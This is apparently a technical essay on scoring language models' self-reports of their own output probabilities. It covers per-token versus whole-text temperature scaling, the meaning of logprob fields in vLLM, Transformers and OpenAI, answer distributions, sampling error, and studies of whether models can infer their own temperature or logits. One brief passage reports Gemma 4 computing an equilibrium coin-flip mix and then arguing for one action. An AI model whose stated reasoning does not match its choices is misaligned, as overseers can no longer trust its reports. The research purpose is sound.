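The default list also starts with penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *Create Completion*, a reference page from the open-model host Fireworks AI, describes a repetition penalty that applies to the prompt as well as the output. Under that penalty, a prompt that asked for a colour and gave red and blue as examples would make both less likely. To specify the sampled distribution exactly, a tester has to report the temperature, the truncation, any other adjustments and the order of the steps.

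### Temperature acts on tokens, not on texts

When an answer has several tokens, the sampler applies the temperature afresh at each one. This is quite different from making likely texts likelier.

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A, at a probability of 0.6, or token B, at 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely texts, each with a probability of 0.06. B leads to only one text, which keeps the whole 0.4 and is by far the likeliest single text. At temperature 0.5, the sampler squares the two first-token probabilities and rescales them:

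$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.52} = 0.308$$

The B text is now less likely. The ten continuations after A stay equally likely at any temperature, so each text that starts with A now has a probability of 0.069.

One could instead apply the temperature to the eleven complete texts:

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 10 \times 0.06^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.196} = 0.816$$

The B text has now become much likelier. The two methods agree only at temperature 1, and away from it they move in opposite directions:

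| Temperature | B text, token by token | B text, whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.816 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.205 |

As the temperature approaches zero, token-by-token scaling drives the probability of B to zero, even though B is the most likely text. The sampler compares 0.6 with 0.4 at the first step and doesn't account for A's share later splitting ten ways. Truncation also ignores later tokens. With top-p at 0.5, the sampler keeps only A at the first step, which rules out B.

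Software applies temperature one token at a time because scaling the probabilities of whole texts would require a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ texts of 20 tokens. Shih and colleagues, who proposed a workable approximation to whole-text scaling in 2023, call the usual method "myopic temperature scaling". Mattei and Loureiro (2026) adopt the term in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, a mathematical study of temperature. They are convinced that the approximation gives a better trade-off between the quality and diversity of texts, but the myopic method is still the one in wide use.

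A tester who has the log-probabilities of some complete answers at temperature 1 might divide them by 0.5 and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, this would set the target for the B text at 82%, although the software produces it 31% of the time. The tester would then mark a model that correctly reported 31% as 51 points too low. The correct method is to adjust the probabilities at every token and then multiply them.

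### Lower temperature, less predictable text

People often describe temperature as a control for randomness, and for a single token that is accurate. The usual measure is *entropy*, which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin and $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ equally likely outcomes. With $\beta = 1/T$, Mattei and Loureiro derive how the entropy $H$ of a next-token distribution changes:

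$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \text{Var}(z)$$

$\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logit of a randomly drawn token. (The formula measures entropy with natural logarithms, which changes only the units.) A variance can't be negative, so lowering the temperature never makes the next token less predictable.

The guarantee does not extend to texts, as Mattei and Loureiro prove with a toy model that writes two tokens. The two options for the first token have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The likelier option leads to a second choice with the same odds, while the other leads to a second token that is 99% certain. As the temperature falls, the first choice shifts towards the option with the less predictable continuation. In their example, the entropy of the two-token text is 1.549 bits at temperature 1 and 1.519 at temperature 0.5. It rises to 1.553 at temperature 0.1, then falls to zero as the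 temperature drops further.

That rise is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave to future work whether the effect matters in real language models. The rise is larger in the example with A and B, where the entropy over the eleven texts is 2.96 bits at temperature 1 and 3.19 bits at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the entropy rises to 3.32 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely texts. (At exactly 0, greedy software would break the ties and always write the same text.) Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole texts would have cut the entropy to 1.30 bits.

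Lowering the temperature makes the likeliest next token more probable, but it can make the likeliest whole answer less probable. A model therefore can't always correct its self-report for a low temperature by giving more extreme probabilities. If it knew it was running at temperature 0.5, it should lower its estimate for B, its likeliest text, rather than raise it.

### What software means by "logprobs"

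Testers can avoid sampling thousands of answers by reading the probabilities from the software that runs the model, usually in a field called "logprobs". Some programs report the values from before the sampler's adjustments and others from after, and the field's name doesn't show which.

vLLM, whose default is to return values from before any adjustment, has a setting with four modes. Two of them are "raw" and give logits or log-probabilities before any processing. The other two are "processed" and give the same quantities after every step, including temperature, top-k and top-p.

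Transformers, a widely used library from the company Hugging Face, can return two fields for each generated token. The *Transformers documentation* defines "logits" as the unprocessed values and "scores" as the processed ones. A tester has to apply the softmax to either of them to get probabilities. The name "scores" is easy to mistake for the network's raw output. The developers added the unprocessed field later, and *ENH*, the note on that change, gives as one reason that users may want the probability of "yes" or "no" as an answer to a question.

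For the colour prompt at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, with temperature applied first, the number for red would depend on the field as follows:

| Program and field | Value for red | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, raw log-probability (default) | −0.693 | 50% |
| vLLM, processed log-probability | −0.307 | 73.5% |
| Transformers, "logits" | 2.303 | 50% after softmax |
| Transformers, "scores" | 4.605 | 73.5% after softmax |

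A study could score a model's report of 73.5% as exactly right using one field and 23.5 points off using the other, with the same model, prompt and sampler.

The meaning of the reported probabilities can also change between versions. vLLM lists its use of raw values among the differences between its first engine, V0, and its successor, V1. A later proposed change to vLLM's code made the processed modes return the final values, because reinforcement learning may need the probabilities that the sampler used. In llama.cpp, an older note titled *server* describes the reported probabilities as those "given the sampling settings", except at temperatures below 0, where the program picked the top token but reported a plain softmax of the logits. Readers may therefore be unable to tell which target a study used if it names the program but not the version and the field.

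The token probabilities that OpenAI returns, on the models that still return any, appear to come from before the temperature step. The code in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a worked guide for developers, sets the temperature to 0 and asks GPT-4o mini to classify a headline about a tennis champion who plays in an orchestra. The returned probabilities are 97.23% for "Art" and 1.39% for "Sports". Probabilities taken after the temperature step would put "Art" at 100%. Temperature 0 is a special case, so this example alone doesn't show which probabilities are returned at 0.5.

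Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) provide better evidence in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They had models play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality, each with a rating from 0 to 5 as the first token. They used the log-probabilities that OpenAI returned to calculate how the ratings would vary at other temperatures. They then checked these calculations for the smallest models by sampling every combination of character and question 50 times at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The samples agreed well with the calculated curves. If OpenAI's values had already included a temperature other than 1, the calculation would have applied temperature twice and the curves would not have matched the samples. The comparison used two summary measures of how much the ratings vary, so errors in individual distributions could have averaged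 out.

A personal blog post, *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API*, says that the API returns values from before temperature and top-p are applied, so changing the temperature doesn't change them and lowering top-p doesn't shorten the list. A tester can run the same check on any provider by sending one prompt several times at each of two temperatures and comparing the values. Several requests are necessary because, according to the post, the values vary between identical requests.

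But temperature and truncation can't explain what one user reported on OpenAI's forum in *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*. GPT-4.1 almost always answered "8", although the returned list gave "7" a higher probability and put both at around one in a hundred million or less. Neither temperature nor truncation can make a less likely token more likely than one that ranked above it, so some other step must have affected either the draw or the list. It is worth checking returned log-probabilities against a few dozen sampled answers before trusting them as a target.

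### From one target to the other

The values from before the adjustments are more useful to keep, because a tester can calculate the sampled distribution from them. Mattei and Loureiro show that the temperature formula gives the same result with log-probabilities as with raw logits, so the logits aren't necessary. The formula does need the log-probabilities of all the tokens, though. For example, at temperature 0.5, a token with probability 0.50 stays at 0.50 if it has one equally likely alternative, but red, which has three less likely alternatives, rises to 0.685.

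A distribution calculated from only the 20 most likely tokens is approximate. Costa and colleagues needed the probabilities of only six digits. When a digit was missing from the list, they gave it the smallest log-probability listed, and using a probability of almost zero instead hardly changed their results. Open-ended prompts are harder, especially at high temperatures, which increase the unlisted tokens' share of the probability. The blog post converts GPT-4o's probabilities for the word after "The quick brown fox jumps over the" to a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.95, which lowers "lazy" from 92.6% to 83.2%. The calculation includes only ten tokens, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

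A tester cannot fully recover the original distribution from the truncated one. In the colour example, where truncation leaves red at 0.735 and blue at 0.265, a tester who knows the temperature can work out that red was originally 1.67 times as likely as blue. But the tester cannot work out that red was originally at 50%, because truncation removed green's 15% and grey's 5%.

Fireworks AI has an option that removes the uncertainty about truncation. For each generated token, it returns the number of tokens that remained eligible after top-p and top-k, and lists them if there are no more than 1,000. A tester who also has the unadjusted log-probabilities of all the eligible tokens can calculate the sampled distribution without knowing the order in which temperature, top-k and top-p were applied. The tester divides those log-probabilities by the temperature and applies the softmax to the eligible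 tokens alone. This works as long as no penalty or other adjustment is active.

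## The frequency of whole answers over repeated runs

Someone who asks how likely a model is to name Paris as the capital of France normally wants "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" to count together. The answer distribution does this. A grouping rule $g$ assigns every complete text $x$ to an answer, and the probability of an answer $a$ is the sum over all the texts that the rule assigns to it:

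$$A(a \mid c) = \sum_{x:\, g(x) = a} P(x \mid c)$$

Here $P(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the system writes exactly the text $x$ after the context $c$. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $x$ under the sampler in use. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines the same sum for the model's own probabilities, but the definition works for any sampler.

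There are too many possible texts to add up their probabilities, so a tester runs the prompt $N$ times, applies the rule to each reply and counts the replies that give answer $a$, written $n_a$. The answer frequency, $n_a / N$, is an estimate of $A(a \mid c)$.

Suppose that a model's reply about the capital of France can start with one of three tokens:

| First token | Probability | Chance that a Paris answer follows | Product |
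|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 |
| "It" | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| "The" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.895 |

The model's first token is "Paris" with probability 0.40, but its whole answer is Paris with probability 0.895. (A reply that starts with "Paris" may not count as that answer, for example "Paris or Lyon, I'm not sure".) A report of 40% would be correct for the first token but 49.5 percentage points too low for the answer.

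In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of calculation to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took the likely alternatives at each token of a reply, sampled many completions from each, and weighted the resulting answers by the tokens' probabilities. Unlike counting answers over repeated runs, this method requires log-probabilities.

### What counts as the same answer

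For maths problems, Nakkiran and colleagues mostly extracted the final answer by pattern matching. For trivia, they used a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to judge whether two answers were equivalent, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would count as the same answer.

Automatic rules can separate answers that mean the same thing or group answers that differ in a key fact, as Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) show in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. A common method uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Such models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence with the same content. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave an average of 0.91 to pairs made up of a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed.

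In the Paris example, if the replies were grouped by their opening word, the largest group would have a frequency of 0.38. Merging Paris with Madrid could raise that figure to 1.00 without any change in the model's probabilities.

Even a perfect reader would sometimes have to choose how to group answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, calls the grouping of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined", because several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction. Its own instructions are to group answers that recommend the same drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These conflict when two drugs belong to the same class, as ibuprofen and naproxen do. If a model recommends ibuprofen in 40 of 100 runs, naproxen in 30 and paracetamol in 30, the most frequent answer has a share of 40% when answers are grouped by drug and 70% when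 they are grouped by class.

### The sampler and the exact prompt

The studies that measure this distribution use different sampling settings. Nakkiran and colleagues ran each question 50 times at temperature 1. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) used 16 runs at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Because temperature acts on one token at a time, no simple formula converts the answer frequencies at one temperature into those at another, and a tester who changes the settings usually has to run the prompt again.

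Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured how much such choices matter. The study had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wins if the choices are Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and Column wins otherwise. Foster varied Row's prize for Top and Left, and labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F. Each game came in 12 versions, with different letters and listing orders. The three open models played each version 40 times, always in a fresh conversation.

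When the models answered immediately, temperature had a large effect on how much their answers varied. For Qwen3.8 27B, the less common choice made up an average of 9% of the replies to each prompt at temperature 0.25 and 29% at temperature 1. The model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on 122 of 216 prompts at temperature 0.25, but on only 7 at temperature 1.

The listing order could matter even more. In one game, Gemma 4 31B, also answering immediately, chose Top in all 240 replies when the prompt listed Top first and in none of 240 when the prompt listed it second. A report of "Top, 50%" would exactly match the pooled frequency but be 50 points off for each prompt the model received. A probability self-report is about one prompt, so a tester should score it against the frequency for that prompt, although averaging over versions is sensible for someone who studies strategy.

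### Before, during and after the answer

The probability of an answer also changes as the model writes its reply. In the Paris example it is 0.895 before the first token, 0.80 once the model has written "The", and 1 or 0 once the reply is complete. These values are consistent, since the average over the possible first tokens is still 0.895. But a report of 90% could be nearly right before the reply begins and 10 points too high one token later.

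In real replies, the change can be abrupt. On one trivia question, Bigelow and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's most likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when the distribution became concentrated on Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues track the same quantity through longer reasoning by sampling 16 continuations every 16 tokens. In one example, the most common answer is 12 at first and later 18.

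How early the answer settles depends partly on what counts as settled. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after a trial answer first matched the final one. In the arithmetic tasks of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning. The second paper's criterion is stricter because the answer must also be correct at every later check. An answer that appears early, disappears and returns late would count as settling early only by the first paper's criterion.

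The natural time for a model to report its output probabilities is before it generates the first token, because a user who asks "How likely are you to say Paris?" is asking about a reply the model hasn't written yet.

### Models that reason first

For a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the sum has another layer. Let $z$ be a possible reasoning text:

$$A(a \mid c) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid c)\, A(a \mid c, z)$$

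If a model's reasoning on the colour prompt leads to a 90% chance of red in 70% of runs and a 10% chance in the other 30%, the model answers red with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$.

The next-token probabilities before the reasoning may be a poor guide to this frequency, because the reasoning can open the same way whichever colour the model ends up choosing. A tester could force an immediate answer and read the probability of "red" there. But as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out, the probability of an answer without thinking is a different quantity from its probability summed over thinking texts. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the two should differ on hard problems. Reasoning is useful because it lets the model compute an answer it couldn't have produced immediately, so the answer is often not available in advance.

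The network may still contain an early trace of its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a test that tries to predict a model's final yes or no from its internal activations just before the reasoning starts. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that a study of this kind scored above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score measures how well the activations separate future yes answers from future no answers. It doesn't give a percentage for either answer, and the activations are not the next-token probabilities.

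The table shows choice probabilities measured in Foster's game with reasoning off and on, at temperature 1 without truncation. Each entry pools 1,440 replies. "×4" and "×8" give Row's special prize as a multiple of the basic one. The last row is the equilibrium, the mix of choices that an opponent can't exploit.

| Model | Reasoning | Top, ×4 | Top, ×8 | Left, ×4 | Left, ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
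| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 65.2% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 52.4% |
| | On | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 55.8% | 97.2% | 32.5% | 28.5% |
| | On | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Off | 54.2% | 55.4% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| | On | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Equilibrium | | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

With reasoning off, the answer is a single letter, so its frequency estimates the letter's unmodified probability, averaged over the versions of the prompt. For Qwen3.8 in the role of Column, that probability is 56% in the ×4 game. With reasoning on, the same weights choose Left 2% of the time. A tester who took the immediate probability as the target for the reasoning model would be 54 points off. (The instructions also differ, since one prompt asks for only a letter and the other for step-by-step thinking.)

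Nemotron's figures for Left are almost the same with and without reasoning, but pooling hides a change in what its choices depended on. Without reasoning, they depended mostly on the letters. With reasoning, Nemotron chose the action listed first in the prompt in 95.5% of its replies as Column.

Gemma 4 could describe a mix without following it, as GPT-4o did when the prompt asked for A with probability 0.7. In all 16 replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for one action. In one reply, it wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

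### Sampling error

An answer frequency is only an estimate. If the true probability is $q$ and the runs are independent, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

The error is largest at $q = 0.5$, and halving it takes four times as many runs. The last column below shows the average gap between a perfect report of 50% and the observed frequency. With only two possible answers, that gap is also the total variation distance.

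| Runs | Standard error at $q = 0.5$ | Average distance of a perfect report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.03 |

A report that matched the model's probabilities exactly would therefore still appear wrong by about 6 points after 50 runs. This apparent error grows with the number of possible answers. With ten equally likely answers and 50 runs, the average total variation distance between a perfect report and the sample is about 0.17.

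A tester should compare the error in a model's reports with the error a perfect reporter would show at the same sample size, not with zero. Foster did the equivalent in a second task, where the prompt told the model to choose an option with a given probability. A model that chose with exactly that probability would still show an average error of about 2.5 points with 120 runs per probability, and about 1.3 points with 480. With access to a random number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an error of 2.1 points over 120 runs, which the test could not distinguish from perfect performance. Without the generator, its error was 16.8 points, far too large to be chance.

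If the score is a squared error, a tester can also subtract the noise, because sampling adds $q(1-q)/N$ on average whatever the report was.

The difference between two estimates has a larger sampling error than either estimate alone. If a model's true distribution stayed at 50/50 throughout its reasoning, two estimates from 16 runs each would still differ by 0.14 on average. Some of the movement in trajectories like those of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues could therefore be noise.

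Repeated runs can also miss rare answers. An answer with a true probability of 5% has an 8% chance of never appearing in 50 runs, so its absence doesn't refute a report of 5%. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the usual estimates understate how varied a model's answers are.

All of these formulas assume independent runs, which means a new conversation each time. If a model gives ten answers in one conversation, the later answers can depend on the earlier ones. When Foster let models see their earlier choices and asked for an even mix, five of the six models switched options in 80–99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each option. It chose the option named in the prompt 50% of the time overall, compared with 74% when it couldn't see its earlier choices.

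### For and against this target

The best argument for using the answer distribution is that it describes the answers users receive. Someone who asks about Paris is unlikely to care how the sentence begins. The distribution can also be estimated without logits, which matters now that Claude models and GPT-6 Astra return no log-probabilities, and it accounts for reasoning even when the reasoning text is unavailable. Foster could measure Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash this way, although their providers return only summaries of the reasoning.

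Some researchers treat this distribution as the model's own. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) call it the "internal answer distribution" and test whether models can summarise it. They define it in a footnote as the answers a model could give if sampled multiple times, and they estimate it from 50 samples at temperature 1.

The word "internal" is questionable because the tester helps create the distribution. The tester, not the network, decides whether ibuprofen and naproxen count as one answer or two, and also sets the temperature and words the prompt. A tester who chooses the grouping rule after seeing the reports could make a bad report look good. In the drug example, a report of 70% for "ibuprofen or something like it" is either exact or 30 points too high, depending on the rule.

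As with the question of how likely a model is to "say yes", a tester can avoid much of the problem by fixing the rule for sorting replies in advance and stating it in the prompt, along with the sampler settings and the moment. If the possible answers are the letters J and F, little is left to dispute. The objection is harder to meet for open-ended questions, where another language model may sort the replies. To report the probability of "Seattle" correctly, a model would then have to predict both its own replies and how Qwen3-14B-Instruct would sort them. Either prediction could cause an error in the report, and the score alone can't show which one did.

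The other drawback is the number of replies needed. Nakkiran and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions per dataset with 50 replies each, or up to 500,000 replies for one model and one style of prompt. If a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer, a tester may be able to run each question only ten times. With ten runs, even a correct report of 50% will differ from the observed frequency by 12 percentage points on average.

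## What information a report could draw on

A model can report a distribution reliably only if information about that distribution reaches the forward passes that produce the report. For the sampled distribution, a short argument suggests that some of the information never does:

1. The sampler's settings are not inputs to the network.
2. If two deployments of a model receive the same context but run at different temperatures, the network therefore computes the same logits for the report in both.
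3. So the content of the report cannot follow the temperature, although the sampler uses that temperature to draw the report.
4. A report can therefore follow the sampled distribution only if the setting reaches the network some other way.

Suppose one deployment answers the colour prompt at temperature 1 without truncation, and another at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9. The correct report for red is 50% in the first and 73.5% in the second. But when a user asks how likely the model is to answer red, the network's logit for each number is the same in both deployments. If the network strongly favours one number, the report will usually be wrong in at least one of them.

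### Where the settings enter

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) writes each step of generation as two operations, a network $\theta$ that gives the logits $y_t$ and a softmax with settings $\phi$ that gives the distribution for the next token $b_t$:

$$y_t = \theta(b_{1:t-1}), \qquad b_t \sim \text{softmax}_{\phi}(y_t)$$

The settings normally appear only in the second operation, but developers could build language models differently. In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) add two small components to a network that use its internal state to choose a temperature and a top-p value for every token. When a prompt included a request for low diversity, the average temperature fell by 0.11 and the average top-p by 0.06.

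In such a model, the same context always leads to the same settings, so the argument doesn't apply. But its reports could still be wrong. Wang and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the new components, so that training didn't connect the chosen temperature with what the model writes about itself.

### What temperature does to the report

Temperature does change how often the sampler draws each possible report. In the earlier example, the model reports 50% in 60 of 100 runs, 60% in 25 and 40% in 15. If each number is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 changes those shares to 81%, 14% and 5%. The reports become more consistent, but their average barely moves, from 51% to 50.9%, while the correct report for red rises from 50% to 68.5%.

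The claim that the report's content can't follow the temperature is slightly too strong. A model could give the report "100" a probability of 0.12 and each whole number from 45 to 55 a probability of 0.08. At temperature 0 it would always report 100%, which is correct because greedy sampling always picks red. At temperature 1 it would report something close to 50% in 88% of runs, which is about right. The logits are the same in both cases, so the change in the report comes entirely from the sampling.

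But this trick is crude. At temperature 0.5, the same model would report 100% in 17% of runs and roughly 50% in the rest, when the correct figure is 68.5%. The trick would also need a different arrangement for each prompt, and ordinary training doesn't push the model towards one.

### A setting stated in the prompt

The simplest way to give the network the setting is to write it in the prompt. The two deployments then have different contexts, so their reports can differ.

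The model still has to convert one distribution into the other, which requires the unmodified probabilities of all four colours, since red's 50% alone doesn't determine its probability at temperature 0.5. The model also needs the order in which the sampler applies temperature and truncation, which determines whether the result is 73.5% or 69.0%. A model that reasons in text could do this arithmetic for four colours. For answers with many tokens, it would have to repeat the adjustment at every token of every likely wording, which is infeasible without a computer program.

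A prompt can also state the wrong setting, as when a tester writes "temperature 0.5" but runs the model at 1. The network then receives the same input as if the statement were true. This is a useful control, because a report that rises from 50% to 68.5% under the false statement is following the prompt and not the sampler. Even when the statement is true, an accurate report is evidence that the model can estimate its unmodified distribution and do the conversion, but not that it can detect its temperature.

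The statement is also part of the context, so it may change the answers themselves. For example, a model might favour common colours after a prompt that mentions a low temperature. A tester therefore has to decide whether the report is about the colour prompt with or without the statement, and sample the answers accordingly.

### A setting inferred from sampled text

After the sampler has drawn some tokens, the context contains traces of the temperature. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) used these traces to get Google's Gemini models to report their own temperature. When asked directly for an estimate, Gemini usually responded that it had no sampling temperature. They then asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants, consider from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low, and end with HIGH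 or LOW.

At temperature 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and reported its temperature as LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and reported HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan regard this as a minimal kind of introspection, because the temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the report. They presented the responses as examples and did not measure accuracy, though they note that it was imperfect.

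Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, a separate study from the earlier comparison across 21 open models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Each prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at each temperature, which gave 567 responses per model.

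The wording of the request largely determined the models' answers. Every model almost always answered HIGH when asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when asked for a factual one, whatever the real temperature.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and had all four models judge the temperature of each one from the prompt and the sentence. Models that judged their own temperature right after writing did no better than other models that judged the same sentences, and neither group did better than chance.

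The two papers disagree about what counts as introspection. Song and colleagues reserve the term for processes that are more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation. That dispute matters less for the choice of target than the papers' agreement that the temperature reaches the report only through the text. A verdict of LOW is also too coarse to correct a probability, because it covers both a temperature of 0.8, where red has a 55% chance, and 0.5, where it has 68.5%.

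Text can reveal much more than this to someone who has the model's probabilities. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, uses maximum likelihood, which means finding the temperature at which the text would have been most probable. If $z_t(b_t)$ is the logit of the token that appeared at position $t$, the best $T$ satisfies

$$\sum_t z_t(b_t) = \sum_t E_T[z_t]$$

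where $E_T[z_t]$ is the average logit of a token drawn at that position at temperature $T$. If the actual tokens have higher logits than temperature 1 would give on average, the estimate is below 1.

The precision of an estimate of $1/T$ depends on how many real choices the text contains. For $n$ similar choices with logits $z$, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n \, \text{Var}(z)}$. The logits of the colour prompt have a variance of 0.36 at temperature 1, so the error is 0.53 after 10 answers and 0.17 after 100. Temperatures of 1 and 0.5 differ by 1 on this scale, so 10 answers would hardly separate them, but 100 easily would. A token that was almost certain to appear adds almost nothing because its variance is close to zero, so a short factual sentence about elephants is poor evidence.

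A model processes its own earlier tokens and computes logits at each position, so the information needed for such an estimate exists inside the network. Song and colleagues' results give no sign that those four models combined the two. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its report has far more of its own text to draw on than one sentence, while a model that immediately answers a user's opening question has none.

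### A default learned in training

If a model always runs at the same sampling setting, training can teach it what it usually outputs, so its reports can match the sampled distribution even if it has no information about the setting.

A model's report could plausibly draw on information about its outputs that it learned from training on those outputs alone. *Me, Myself, and π* trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to produce particular labels, out of 50 random ones, as the first or second word after each prompt. The training included no questions about the model itself, but afterwards the model was better at naming the right label when asked "What will my first word likely be?" The test allowed only the 50 labels as outputs and asked for a word, not a probability. Developers could also train a model's reports directly on how often it gives each answer.

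Accuracy of this kind may come from a stored fact. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this possibility for fine-tuned models whose reports of how heavily they weighted different considerations correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. Fine-tuning might have updated the models' stored knowledge about their preferences, so that they retrieved a fact about themselves without monitoring the decision. One sign of a stored fact is that the report stays the same when a tester changes the temperature, even though the answer frequencies change.

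Some providers no longer let users change the sampler settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the ban on non-default settings also covers Claude Opus 5, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists a fixed temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99 for that model. A top-p of 0.99 removes at most 1% of the probability at each token, so at temperature 1 the sampled distribution of a single token is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the unmodified one. The argument about settings therefore hardly matters in practice for short answers from such a model, though it matters a great deal for open models, whose users choose the temperature.

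### What remains of the logits

The logits appear only at the very end of a forward pass, and the next pass receives the sampled token rather than the logits. The unmodified distribution may therefore be hard to report, even though the network computes it without any outside setting.

Later passes can also draw on stored *activations*, the intermediate values that each layer of the network computed for earlier tokens. These don't include the logits either, because the logits are computed after the last layer and each layer reads only values from the layers below it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) makes the same point and adds that models may plausibly have access to an "upstream correlate", an earlier internal signal that rises and falls with the output probabilities.

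If a user sends the colour prompt, gets an answer and then asks how likely that answer was, the activations from the original prompt are still available. The later question doesn't change them, because in these networks a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. But the context now also contains the answer, so a model that reports a high probability for "red" may be using only the fact that "red" appeared.

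Models reuse stored activations for some reports. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B states its confidence that an answer is correct. Much of the confidence signal was already present at the line break right after the answer, before the model was asked for a rating. When they blocked the model's attention to that line break while it produced the rating, the rating changed in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention to a neighbouring token. Blocking attention to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking attention to the neighbouring token.

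Kumaran and colleagues also altered the activations at the last token before the answer, the position that produces the logits for the answer's first token, but the stated confidence didn't change. The log-probabilities of the answer explained only 10% of the variation in confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This shows that a model can have a usable internal signal about its answer that mostly doesn't come from its output probabilities. It doesn't show that models can't report those probabilities, because the ratings were about whether the answer was correct.

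With training, models can recover some of the distribution itself. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained a small open model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, to answer questions about the logits it had computed at earlier tokens in a conversation. The baseline in the table is the most frequent training answer for the same token and type of question.

| Question about an earlier token | Trained model correct | Baseline correct |
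|---|---|---|
| Which token was the first, second, third (and so on) most likely to come next? | 38.2% | 9.1% |
| Which token was most likely, apart from the one that came next? | 67.9% | 14.1% |
| What probability did the token that came next have? | 36.1% | 26.3% |
| What was the entropy of the distribution? | 53.8% | 21.8% |

The trained model's advantage over the baseline was smallest on the probability question, which is the closest to a self-report. That question is also a strict test, since the answer had to match to the whole percentage point. On the items the baseline got wrong, the trained model was still exactly right about 25% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

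A report might be accurate without depending on the quantity it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on internal signals produced reports that did not causally depend on those signals, and that changing the signals during training fixed this. Geiping has some evidence against the simplest version of the problem. The training changed the network, which also changed many of the correct answers. In those cases, the model mostly gave the new correct answer rather than the old one.

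### Prompts the model has not yet answered

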